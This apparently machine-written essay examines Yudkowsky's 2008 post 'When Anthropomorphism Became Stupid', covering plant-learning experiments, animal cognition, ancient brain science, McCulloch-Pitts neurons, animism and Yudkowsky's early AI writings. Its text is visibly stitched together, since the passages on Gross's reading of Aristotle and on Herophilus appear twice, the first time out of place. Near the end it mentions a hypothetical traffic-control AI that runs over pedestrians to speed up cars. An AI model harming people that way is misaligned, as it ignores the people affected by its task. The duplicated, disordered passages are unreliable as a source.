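# Yudkowsky's "When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid" and the projection of human minds onto AI

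## What the 2008 post argues

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, especially thoughts, feelings and motives, to something that is not human. Animism is the view that natural things such as trees, rivers and hills have spirits, wills or personhood. The two overlap when, for example, a villager thinks a river flooded the village out of anger, which gives the river both a will and a human motive. Most educated people today would call that belief a mistake, though they might struggle to say what they know that the villager didn't.

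Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, took up that question in *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, a short post of 16 August 2008. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The post is part of the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning that he wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009 and later collected as a book.

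The post appeared in the middle of a run of posts about morality. The previous one was "Hot Air Doesn't Disagree", according to *[SEQ RERUN] When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, part of a 2012 project in which readers revisited the essays. In that post, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a fox and a rabbit are having a moral disagreement about who gets to eat whom. This context explains why a misbehaving puppy appears among the rocks and rivers in *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*. The puppy may puzzle readers of the book, where the essay is placed between one on neurons and one on a priori knowledge.

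### Weird, but not stupid

Yudkowsky opens by stating that "most things in the universe don't have minds", then spends several paragraphs defending the people who thought otherwise. Hunter-gatherers know that some lumps of flesh contain thoughts, so they might suppose that some lumps of wood do too. Their muscles move when they will them to, and the water in a river also moves. If the river floods the camp, they can reasonably guess that it is angry, as they would if someone punched them in the nose, because nothing available to them rules this out.

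Yudkowsky thinks modern readers find belief in river spirits ridiculous because they confuse weirdness with stupidity. The belief is weird to us in the sense that nobody in our tribe holds it. He jokes that for a very long time nobody believed the "obviously stupid" idea that the Earth moves while seeming to stand still. What looks obvious depends on what else a person knows, so we need to explain why it seems obvious that a river has no mind. Yudkowsky cites no anthropology for this account. He reconstructs how the inference could seem sensible to someone making it, and the reconstruction does not depend on any particular people having reasoned that way.

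Yudkowsky argues that anthropomorphism became stupid once people learned that the brain is a vast tangle of connected cells, that natural selection builds complicated organs, and that thinking is a kind of computation. He gives no date for the change and doubts that there was a sharp one.

### Five cases

The argument itself comes as a string of examples, each a thing that someone might look at and now say something new about.

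With a tree, a person with a good microscope can look for anything that does complex information processing and fail to find it. The tree's behaviour gives no sign of it either. That leaves thought hidden so well that it never affects what the tree does, and here Yudkowsky brings in evolution. Natural selection favours a structure through its effects on survival and reproduction. A thinking apparatus with no effects would have had nothing to build it. (It could in principle be a by-product of something useful, but a by-product as intricate as a brain is hard to credit.)

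We can tell that a river has no brain without examining it under a microscope. Brains became complex because living things copy themselves with inherited variation, and some copies did better than others over a huge number of generations. Flowing water contains no patterns that reproduce this way, so it can't develop anything as complex and well suited to a job as a brain.

Yudkowsky next considers whether an atom could be angry. Because anger feels simple to the person who has it, somebody might imagine a speck of it in every particle. He answers that anger is a complicated process and an atom has too few parts to hold it. He allows for the far-fetched possibility that quarks contain whole universes of smaller particles. Even so, nobody has seen a sign of atomic anger, so it would make no difference to anything we observe.

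Yudkowsky argues that a rock has no means of forming an intention to roll downhill, since it lacks even the "simple search trees" of a chess program, the branching sets of moves and replies that the program works through. He attributes the idea that rocks have this intention to Aristotle, which is a loose reading. Aristotle thought stones move towards a natural place, but that doesn't amount to wanting to get there.

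Yudkowsky argues that a puppy does not become a moral reasoner just because its parents push it to the ground when it does something wrong. He writes that moral reasoning arose in response to more complex social challenges than those a puppy faces, and that its full human form came from selection pressure over "linguistic arguments about tribal politics".

Apart from the puppy, the cases depend on the same three questions: whether the thing contains machinery for complex information processing, whether its behaviour shows any such processing, and whether natural selection or another such process could have put the machinery there. The tree argument uses all three, while the river argument relies almost entirely on the third. The third question has to allow for processes other than natural selection because the chess program in the rock example got its search trees from programmers.

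The argument is weak in one place, because Yudkowsky doesn't say how "complex" information processing has to be. A river or a rock does no such processing at all, so no threshold is needed to rule it out, but living things are harder to judge.

### Do trees process information?

One commenter on *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* pointed out that a tree has to determine which way to grow and where to send its roots. When insects chew a leaf, the tree sends poison to that leaf or spreads it around nearby, depending on the insect's habits, and it responds early to chemicals from damaged neighbours. The commenter didn't know whether any of this involved learning and thought nobody had done the experiments. Another commenter argued that cells in many tissues exchange electrical and chemical signals, so if a network of neurons computes, other tissues may as well.

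People had been experimenting on plants for a long time, mostly on *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, which folds its leaves when touched. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) traces this work back to the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer, who found that the leaflets respond less and less to repeated stimulation, an effect called habituation. In one later test, leaflets that had stopped folding under drops of water still folded at the touch of a finger, which counts against the explanation that the plant was exhausted.

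The best-known modern version is *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put potted Mimosa on a rail and dropped them 15 centimetres, which closes the leaves without harming the plant. Each of 56 plants went through seven series of 60 drops within a day. Leaves began reopening after the first four to six drops, and by the end of training they had stopped closing. The effect was stronger in dim light, where a plant loses more of its limited energy by closing its leaves. When the team then shook the plants for five seconds, the leaves folded again, which showed that they were still able to close. Ten minutes later, the leaves again stayed open through a further series of drops.

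Six days later, plants in dim light responded just as they had at the end of training, while those in bright light had lost about 23 per cent of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the leaves only at the end of each series, so a plant might have forgotten everything and habituated again within a few drops. They think a further test rules this out, since the response was still there 28 days after training, even in plants moved to different light. The basic effect holds up fairly well outdoors. A study of wild plants in Costa Rica, *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021), found habituation to very light touch but none to simulated leaf damage.

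Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes it in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when disturbed but gradually stops responding. Two years later, Gagliano made the stronger claim that peas can learn to connect one event with another.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, modelled their experiment on Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a sound that had regularly preceded food. They grew 45 pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes, using blue light, which pea shoots naturally grow towards, in place of the food and a small fan in place of the sound. For three days the fan came on before the light, in the same arm of the tube for some plants and in the opposite arm for others, and the side with the light kept changing. On the fourth day 26 seedlings got only the fan, placed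 so that a plant that had learned how the fan's position predicted the light's would grow away from the arm where it last had light. The other 19, which had the same training, got neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed plants grew into the arm where the light had last been. Of the 26 that got the fan, split into two groups of 13, 62 per cent of one group and 69 per cent of the other grew the way their training predicted. That is 17 out of 26, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in twelve. The evidence for learning therefore lies in the contrast with the 19 undisturbed plants, but the results would look much the same if the fan simply disrupted growth towards the light.

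Kasey Markel, a plant biologist at the University of California, Davis, noticed this and added controls for it when repeating the experiment. In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Markel put 320 seedlings through the four main conditions but could use only 203, because the others grew too fast or too slowly. An observer with no other role in the work scored the plants in random order, whereas in the original study the experimenters did the scoring themselves.

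| Position of fan and light in training | Gagliano and colleagues, 2016 | Markel, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | p = 0.0027 (13 and 10 plants) | p = 0.335 (61 and 60 plants) |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | p = 0.0017 (13 and 9 plants) | p = 0.387 (42 and 40 plants) |

Each row compares plants that got the fan on the fourth day with plants that had the same training but no fan that day. The p value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the fan on that day had no effect on where the plants grew. Markel found no sign that the fan itself attracted or repelled the plants. Surprisingly, the seedlings left undisturbed on the fourth day showed only a slight lean towards the last light.

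In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues, the original team, argued that light has to produce a dependable response before a plant can learn to anticipate it, and that stray light in Markel's crowded growth chamber had probably spoiled the response. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, agreed that the weak response made learning harder to detect, but replied that the perfect response in the 2016 study was the odd result. Seedlings of another species barely begin to bend after an hour of light, and the peas got only an hour at a time. The comment partly defends the hypothesis, but it is a weaker defence of the 2016 finding, because Markel could not reproduce the undisturbed plants' perfect record.

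Nobody has settled the matter since. In *Associative learning in plants* (2021), Fatima Cvrčková and a colleague at Charles University in Prague noticed that one laboratory had raised its seedlings under white fluorescent lamps and the other under red and blue LEDs. They add that if a change of lamp makes a plant's learning disappear, one may doubt how much that learning matters to plants. A group that includes the philosopher Paco Calvo, a leading advocate of research on plant cognition, also tried to repeat the pea experiment. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems the group found would need to be solved first. More recently, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that tomatoes can link ultrasound with drought, but that study measured gene expression, so it does not repeat the pea result.

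The most ambitious new claim is that plants may be able to count. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) kept Mimosa in a tent for 74 days on a repeated cycle of two days of light followed by a day of darkness. After about 15 days, the plants moved more in the hours before dawn on days when light was due than on days when it wasn't. The pattern continued when the experimenters shortened the days from 24 hours to 20, so the plants were not just following a 72-hour rhythm. The result is striking, but it comes from one camera filming one group of plants, and Vishton and Bartosh call for replication with more controls.

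Read literally, Yudkowsky's statement "I don't see anything in the tree's biology that's doing complex information-processing" was too hasty, since plants combine signals about light, water, gravity and damage, and adjust their growth and chemistry in response. But he was ruling out a tree with thoughts and a will, and the experiments do little to weaken that conclusion. In *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review sympathetic to plant research, Rosciglione (2026) rates the Mimosa habituation as reported but still open to interpretation and the pea result as not robustly replicated. Rosciglione considers some plant responses fair test cases for a minimal, unconscious kind of cognition. None of them is evidence of a mind that represents and deliberates.

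Habituation in particular is weak evidence, since even a single cell can do it. The pea result would have been a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's argument if it had held up, because associative learning had been reliably found only in animals. Even then, much of the argument would survive, because natural selection acts on plants but not on rivers. It has had ample opportunity to give plants useful responses, and the test allows for finding them.

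### Do puppies reason about right and wrong?

Unlike the tree, the puppy has a brain, and one exasperated commenter on *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* wrote that it is "obviously" engaged in complex information processing, "using neurons no less". Yudkowsky was denying only that the puppy reasons morally, and readers disagreed about what counts as moral reasoning. Some said that dogs know right from wrong in a rough way, since a dog scolded for one thing will avoid similar things, much as a small child does. Another reader noticed that the phrase "in their full-fledged human form" seems to allow for less developed forms in other animals, and asked whether moral reasoning is anything more than morality with language added. In 2012 a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid* suggested that dogs may have a morality without being able to reflect on it, which is probably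 compatible with what Yudkowsky meant.

The sharper complaint was about evidence. Yudkowsky presents it as current theory that human moral reasoning evolved through verbal arguments about tribal politics. One reader asked for a reference supporting that claim, not evolutionary psychology in general, and noted that Yudkowsky had given none there or in earlier posts. Another said that game theory, group selection and kin selection sound just as plausible as explanations of why we feel moral, and that plausibility is not enough. These objections were fair. The tribal-politics story may be true, but Yudkowsky only asserts it here. The puppy example doesn't depend on it. A puppy that stops biting after a shove has shown that it learns from shoves, as both a moral reasoner and a simple learner would. Telling them apart would take an experiment in which they behave differently, and another commenter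 reasonably asked what that experiment would be.

Scientists who study animals have also long argued about anthropomorphism. In the mid-1980s the American psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed "critical anthropomorphism", in which researchers imagine themselves in the animal's place, using everything known about its senses, ecology and evolutionary history, and treat the resulting ideas as hypotheses to test. He and Jesus Rivas used the method to study why female anacondas grow so much larger than males. The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that the method is unscientific, however carefully researchers use it. Burghardt replies that he offered it only as a source of ideas to test, never as an explanation of behaviour.

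Mike Dacey's *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* separates three uses of the word "anthropomorphism": the error of crediting animals with human traits they lack, the belief that they have such traits, whether or not they do, and a way of thinking in which we understand other creatures by analogy with ourselves. Yudkowsky's title uses the word to name a mistake. Dacey prefers the third use, and treats this way of thinking as a mental shortcut that evolved for dealing with people and that we apply to everything else without noticing. Like other shortcuts, it often misleads us, but not always.

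This affects how the bias should be corrected. The traditional remedy is Morgan's Canon, a nineteenth-century rule whose modern form is to prefer the simplest psychological process that predicts the behaviour. Dacey thinks it a poor remedy because it is based on the assumption that we always overestimate animals' intelligence. He also doubts that telling people to avoid a bias does much good. In studies of racial bias, thinking of a specific counterexample worked better than a general instruction to be accurate. He is arguing by analogy here, since those studies did not ask anyone to judge an animal's mind.

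### Two different errors

Two of Dacey's examples show why it is useful to distinguish the different mistakes that the word "anthropomorphism" covers. In a classic 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short cartoon of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as acting on purpose, though the shapes had no minds. The second example is a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee whom the United States sent into space in 1961, grinning on the way to the capsule. People tend to see excitement or pride in the picture, but Dacey explains that this expression is a fear grin in chimpanzees. Ham did have a mind, and fear takes no less intelligence than happiness, so these viewers only misread his emotion.

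Yudkowsky's post is mainly about the mistake people made with the shapes, which was to see a mind where there is none. Somebody might make the same mistake with his tree, river, atom or rock, and the test about machinery, behaviour and origins is a way of catching it. The test would not help with Ham, because anyone can grant that a chimpanzee has a brain, that the brain processes information and that natural selection built it, and still misread the grin. Reading it correctly takes knowledge of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky raises this second mistake, misreading a mind that does exist, only in the puppy example, where he has to rely on a separate theory about the evolution of morality, the least supported claim in the post.

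The post barely discusses artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky mentions the chess program in half a sentence, to show that the rock compares badly with it, and says nothing about what an AI would want or how it would treat people. He makes those arguments in other writings, and they concern the mistake people made with Ham more than the one they made with the shapes.

Gross (1995), in *Aristotle on the Brain*, points out that Aristotle still ranked the brain second only to the heart, and credited human intelligence to a brain large enough to keep an unusually hot heart cool. Gross thinks Aristotle mistakenly ranked the heart above the brain because he didn't study patients. The best evidence about the brain at the time came from people with head injuries, but Aristotle had no interest in medicine, and most of the 49 kinds of animal he dissected were cold-blooded.

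The nerves were discovered next, in Alexandria in the early third century BC, when Herophilus dissected human bodies, including some living people, and traced the nerves to the brain. He recognised that they carry sensation and voluntary movement. Engelhardt (2018), in *Cerebral localization of the mind and higher functions The beginnings*, repeats the usual view that he also placed the mind in one of the brain's cavities. Leith disputes this in *Herophilus and Erasistratus on the hēgemonikon*, arguing that the reports behind it go back to a Stoic philosopher's response to Herophilus, and that Herophilus apparently didn't assign thought to any organ. If Leith is right, Herophilus discovered the nervous system without concluding that people think with their brains.

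## When people stopped seeing minds in nature

Yudkowsky attributes the decline of anthropomorphism to three discoveries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, about the brain's tangled cells, natural selection and computation. By then people had been arguing against minds in nature for more than two thousand years, and for most of that time physicians had good evidence about what the brain does.

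In *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, Yudkowsky asks when the brain's central role stopped being a guess. He suggests it may have been when someone traced the nerves and found that cutting their connection to the brain blocks movement and sensation, but he says he doesn't know enough history to answer. Galen, a Greek physician working in Rome, publicly demonstrated almost exactly this effect in the second century AD.

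### Finding the mind in the brain

Alcmaeon of Croton, who probably wrote between 500 and 450 BC, was the first Greek to make the brain the organ of sensation and thought. Yudkowsky calls him a Pythagorean, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alcmaeon* (2003), the great majority of scholars since 1950 have regarded him as independent of the Pythagoreans. Yudkowsky also says that he had traced the optic nerve from the eye to the brain. According to the same entry, there is evidence only that he cut out an animal's eyeball and saw a channel leading towards the brain, and nothing suggests that he opened the skull to follow it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Alcmaeon was still guessing, but on this evidence the guess rested on even less observation than Yudkowsky supposes.

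Aristotle knew of the idea but rejected it. He placed sensation and movement in the heart and thought the brain cooled it. Because boiling a brain leaves a hard, earthy residue, he concluded that the brain was made of water and earth, which he considered naturally cold. Gross (1995) points out in *Aristotle on the Brain* that Aristotle still ranked the brain second only to the heart, and attributed human intelligence to a brain large enough to cool an unusually hot heart. Gross attributes the mistake to Aristotle's lack of experience with patients. The best evidence about the brain at the time came from people with head injuries, but Aristotle had little interest in medicine, and most of the 49 kinds of animal he dissected were cold-blooded.

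Herophilus, who discovered the nervous system, dissected human bodies, and some living people too, in Alexandria in the early third century BC. He traced the nerves to the brain and recognised that they carry sensation and voluntary movement. Engelhardt (2018), in *Cerebral localization of the mind and higher functions The beginnings*, repeats the usual view that he also placed the mind in one of the brain's cavities. Leith disputes this in *Herophilus and Erasistratus on the hēgemonikon*. He argues that the reports behind it go back to a Stoic philosopher's response to Herophilus, and that Herophilus apparently didn't assign thought to any organ, even to the brain.

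Galen did draw that conclusion, and he set out to prove it on pigs. *Claire Bubb looks at one aspect of dissection in the ancient world*, by a classicist at New York University, describes the experiment. His teachers had already silenced animals by cutting the spinal cord. Galen chose a pig that squealed loudly, and his assistants tied it down and exposed the nerves between its ribs. They threaded a string under each nerve and made a slipknot. When they pulled the knots tight, the pig fell silent but could still move the rest of its body, and when they loosened them, it squealed again. Because the effect could be undone, this is much better evidence than a cut, after which an animal might fall silent from shock or loss of blood.

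Galen concentrated on the voice because the Stoics argued that speech comes out of the chest, so the mind that produces it must be there too. *History of the recurrent laryngeal nerve* (Kaplan, Salti and colleagues, 2009) describes another demonstration, in which he silenced a pig by cutting a nerve that runs from the brain down towards the heart and then back up to the larynx.

Galen summed up his case in a syllogism: the ruling part of the soul is where the nerves begin, the nerves begin in the brain, so the ruling part is in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galen* (2016) notes that the first premise is neither true by definition nor observable. Galen reached it by defining the ruling part as the source of perception and voluntary movement, a definition he thought his opponents shared. His experiments on pigs are therefore strong evidence about movement but rather weaker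 evidence about thought.

This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's question, but he had already seen why it isn't enough. Someone can accept all of it and still think that a "mysterious spirit" moves through the nerves, and that wood and water carry the same spirit by other means. Galen himself held that the soul works through *pneuma*, a kind of refined breath. In the seventeenth century, Descartes and the English physician Thomas Willis still explained the brain by the flow of "animal spirits". *On the Sacred Disease*, a Greek medical work on epilepsy from around 400 BC, named the brain as the organ of thought but placed the source of its intelligence outside the body, in the air.

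### From a tangle to a circuit

Yudkowsky also looked for the first person to see the brain's tangle of cells and guess that it was processing information. He rules out Camillo Golgi, because anatomists knew about the tangle before him. In 1873 Golgi, an Italian physician, found a silver stain that completely blackens only a few of the cells in a slice of brain, so an observer can follow their branches. He thought the branches joined into one continuous net. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain and argued from 1888 that the cells are separate. He later added that signals enter each cell through its shorter branches and leave along one long fibre. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's view. Cajal was largely right, which matters here because separate cells with an input end and an output end can form a circuit.

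Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, are the best candidates for the people Yudkowsky was looking for. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. Because a statement is likewise either true or false, they could use logic to describe a network of cells.

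Their model neuron works in steps of time. At each step every cell is either firing (1) or silent (0). Some of a cell's inputs excite it and others inhibit it. It fires at the next step if the number of active exciting inputs reaches a fixed threshold and no inhibiting input is active. Take a cell with two exciting inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2:

| A | B | Sum | Does the sum reach 2? | Cell at the next step |
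|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |

The cell fires only if both inputs fired, so it computes "A and B". With a threshold of 1 it would compute "A or B". If B inhibits the cell instead, and the threshold is 1, it computes "A and not B".

Three cells of this kind can together compute "A or B, but not both", which no single one can. One computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and the third fires if either of them does. When A and B fire together, each blocks the cell that the other excites, so the third stays silent. None of the cells understands the rule they follow together. This helps with Yudkowsky's point about the angry atom because it shows how a process can need several parts in the right arrangement even when its result looks simple.

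The Brains Blog's *The Computational Theory of Cognition* credits the invention of the mathematics of neural networks to the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky and his group, which included Pitts. McCulloch and Pitts's new step was to make the network digital and connect it to Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing had described in 1936. In his title, Piccinini (2004) calls their 1943 paper *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*. Hobbes had called reason "nothing but reckoning" in 1651, but he did not explain how flesh could reckon. McCulloch and Pitts offered an explanation, though they showed only that the simplified neurons in their model could do logic, and real neurons are much more complicated.

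### Did Aristotle's rocks want to fall?

Yudkowsky uses the idea of computation to ask where a rock would get the intention to roll downhill, "as Aristotle once thought". But in Book VIII of the *Physics*, Aristotle comes close to denying that rocks have such an intention. He says that heavy things do not move themselves, since only living things do that. If a stone could start itself falling, it could also stop itself, as a walking animal can. The stone has in it a source of being moved, which is different from a power to start moving. It is moved by whatever made it heavy or, only incidentally, by whatever removes the thing holding it up.

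Yudkowsky's view has some basis in Aristotle, who believed that nature acts for ends and whose idea that a stone has a natural place is part of that belief. But in Book II Aristotle says that spiders and plants also act for ends, without deliberating. Scholars disagree about whether this extends to inanimate things such as rain. David Furley and David Sedley both read a passage about rain and crops as meaning that even rain falls for a purpose, though not that it wants to fall, while others think Aristotle mentions the rain only to set out an opponent's view.

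Descartes thought he had grown up attributing a mind to heaviness. In 1641 he wrote that he used to think heaviness carried bodies towards the centre of the earth as if it knew where the centre was, and that only a mind can know anything. This is essentially Yudkowsky's complaint about the rock, and Descartes made it without good microscopes, Darwin or computers.

### Critics before Darwin

People objected long before Descartes. Xenophanes, a Greek poet born around 570 BC, noticed that Ethiopians gave their gods dark skin and snub noses, while Thracians gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. This is still a good argument, because pictures of the gods that vary with the people who make them are evidence about those people. He also said that the rainbow, which the Greeks called the goddess Iris, is a coloured cloud.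 But he objected to human features, not to minds in general, since he believed in one god who moves everything by thought.

*On the Sacred Disease* argues that epilepsy strikes only people with too much phlegm, and that a god would have no reason to be so selective. In a passage that Gross quotes, it compares the people who first called the disease sacred to "witch-doctors, faith-healers, quacks, and charlatans", who brought in the gods to hide their failure to treat it. The text was right to ask whether the pattern of cases looked like anyone's choice, although it wrongly explained the disease as phlegm getting into the blood vessels when it can't drain from the brain.

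In *A Free Enquiry into the Vulgarly Received Notion of Nature* (1686), the Anglo-Irish chemist Robert Boyle attacked the habit of treating nature as an agent. People said water rises in a pump because nature abhors a vacuum. Boyle objected that lifeless matter can't abhor anything or follow a law it knows nothing about, and he explained the rise by the pressure of the air. Air pressure also explains why a suction pump can't lift water more than about ten metres, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nature abhors a vacuum. Boyle also had religious motives, because he thought treating nature as an agent took credit away from God.

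David Hume came closest to the post's opening. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), he wrote that people tend to imagine everything as like themselves. They see "human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds", and unless experience and reflection correct them, they suspect malice in whatever hurts them, which would include a river that floods the camp.

So there were good reasons to reject the idea of an angry river long before the nineteenth century. Xenophanes and Hume explained why people would see human qualities in nature whether or not they were there, and Boyle had a physical cause that fitted events better than a motive did. This doesn't quite contradict Yudkowsky, who says only that a hunter-gatherer had no obvious reason to doubt the river's spirit. But an educated reader in 1757 could see that the belief was probably wrong without the three discoveries Yudkowsky cites.

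### What Darwin added

None of these writers could explain why a river couldn't have a mind. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that, for all we know, God could give suitably arranged matter the power to think. If God can give minds to matter, it is hard to say which things won't have them. Natural selection is much more restrictive because it works only on things that reproduce, which excludes rivers.

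Living things had been harder to explain without a mind than rivers. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He argued that it must have had a maker because its parts fit together for a purpose, and that the same was true of an eye. He anticipated the objection that animals come from other animals, and replied that a watch that could build more watches would only make its maker more impressive.

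Hume had criticised this kind of argument decades earlier, partly by suggesting that the world resembles a plant or an animal as much as a machine. But he had no detailed explanation of how eyes came to be, and even in *The Natural History of Religion* he wrote that the frame of nature "bespeaks an intelligent author", though scholars question how sincere he was. Darwin supplied an explanation in 1859. He had admired Paley as a student, and later wrote that Paley's argument fails now that we know about natural selection. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that Darwin "made it possible to be an intellectually fulfilled atheist".

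This gives Yudkowsky a good reply to the early critics. People can stop believing in a mind before they can explain what the mind was supposed to explain, but until they can, they have no full answer to someone who cites the eye as evidence of design. His dates are about right for plants and animals but fit rocks and rivers less well. Paley began by contrasting the watch with a stone, which for all he knew had lain on the heath for ever, and he saw nothing in the stone that called for a designer. Darwin's theory also didn't stop people from reading human aims into nature, as biologists' later errors about group selection showed.

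### Talking with trees

Yudkowsky assumes that animists had a theory about rivers and got it wrong. The English anthropologist Edward Tylor took much the same view in *Primitive Culture* (1871), the book that made "animism" a standard term. Many anthropologists now reject this view.

Nurit Bird-David, in *"Animism" Revisited* (1999), drew on her fieldwork with the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in South India. One woman pointed out a stone that she said had come towards her while she was digging for roots. She called it a *devaru*, which Bird-David translates roughly as a "superperson". The Nayaka say this only of particular stones. Bird-David argues that they single out a stone because of what has happened between it and someone, and that much of their knowledge consists in keeping up such relationships. She contrasts "talking with trees" with the modern habit of cutting trees into parts to learn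 about them. Yudkowsky does more or less the latter with his microscope.

Philippe Descola, a French anthropologist who lived with the Achuar of the upper Amazon, argues in *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2005) that animism is one of four basic ways of sorting the world. Animists think that many other beings have an inner life like ours in a different kind of body. Modern Westerners tend to think that all bodies are made of the same stuff and that only humans have a full inner life. Descola doesn't treat animism as a failed attempt at the Western view. His fieldwork fits the post's examples badly, since the Achuar believe that many plants and animals have souls but that pebbles, rivers, and most insects and fish do not.

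This work undermines the post's guess about how animists think. Yudkowsky says they gave spirits to trees, rocks and streams "because, hey, why not?", but the people studied include some stones but not others, and leave out the river. The work does much less to weaken his conclusion. If talking with a tree is only a way of living attentively in a forest, it involves no claim about what is inside the tree for Yudkowsky's test to refute. But if the speaker also believes that the tree can hear and understand, it is fair to ask what in the tree does the hearing and understanding, and neither Bird-David nor Descola tries to answer that.

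## Yudkowsky's extension of the argument to AI, 2001 to 2025

The 2008 post is about things that have no mind, but when Yudkowsky writes about AI, he usually grants that the machine has one and asks which parts of human psychology it would share. He began doing this in 2001.

### A punch in the nose

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what a machine would do if somebody punched it in the nose. A person would probably want to hit back. Yudkowsky thinks an inexperienced AI would more likely decide not to stand in the same place next time. An AI that knew a little more about people might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself every so often.

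To invent hitting back, the AI would have to work out that the person meant to do damage, and that the target was the AI itself and not just its nose or its memory chips. It would also need to see the two of them as opponents, like players in a chess game, and to know that people are less likely to punch those who punch back. Even then, it might conclude that hitting a human in front of a hostile crowd was not worth the trouble.

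People skip these steps because evolution gave them an instinct to hit back. Genes don't store explanations, and neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, are too slow to work through the reasons during a fight. A computer could recheck its reasons each time using almost no time or computing power. Replacing those reasons with a reflex would leave it worse off, because the reflex would also trigger when hitting back did harm.

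Yudkowsky writes that complex adaptations "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code". His argument is that complicated machinery needs a process that builds it. Here he applies it to a single instinct in a machine that can otherwise think, and he later used it against the idea that a river has a brain.

The 2001 conclusion is fairly reassuring, since it rules out the usual film plot in which robots resent their makers and rebel. But a footnote describes a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to speed up the cars. The AI has no hostility towards pedestrians, but it also has no concept that running them over is bad. An AI without human resentment may also lack human concern, and Yudkowsky came to emphasise this half of the argument.

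He also noted an exception for an AI that had read the archives of the internet, which would have seen thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back. A fairly stupid one might copy that response from human literature, he wrote, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. He treated this as a side issue, which was reasonable in 2001, when nobody was building AI mainly by training it on human writing.

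### Asking your own brain

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) explained why people project human minds onto AI. People can't calculate what another person's brain will do, so they predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place and seeing what their own brain comes up with, which he calls querying your own brain.

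This works because human brains are so alike, for which Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 (2 to the tenth power) would then have all ten and so the whole organ. Natural selection can't build much out of parts that so rarely occur together, so complicated machinery has to be nearly universal within a species. People differ in temperament, but they all have the brain machinery for anger and disgust.

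An AI has no such family connection to us, yet people still use their own minds as a model for it. Yudkowsky's example is Agent Smith, a computer program in the 1999 film *The Matrix*. Smith is cool and expressionless at first. Later, while interrogating a human prisoner, he admits how much humanity disgusts him, and his face shows disgust the way human faces do everywhere. The filmmakers meant to portray an emotionless machine but gave it a human emotion.

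Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said they believed God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole earth, and made the same kind of mistake, though to a lesser extent. Some of this may come from storytelling, which puts events in order whatever the teller believes. Even so, the experiment supports his claim that people can sincerely say an AI is unlike a person and still picture it as one.

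In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this way of predicting others "empathic inference". The title is a term science-fiction fans use for aliens who think like modern English-speakers, even if they are made of crystal. He cites natural selection, which builds complex machines and has no emotions, against the claim that any sufficiently capable mind must have something like them.

The 2006 chapter describes a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner and the rest of biological life in a slightly larger circle around it. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The map is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be like us, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what the AI will be like, because engineers don't choose designs from the map at random.

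### How a wrong conclusion survives

The fullest account of the error is *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which Yudkowsky posted on 4 August 2008, twelve days before the post about rivers. He defines the core fallacy of anthropomorphism as expecting "the black box of your brain" to predict something whose causal structure is too different from a human brain's to justify the expectation. This definition also covers predictions about things without minds, so someone can commit the fallacy about evolution while knowing that evolution doesn't think.

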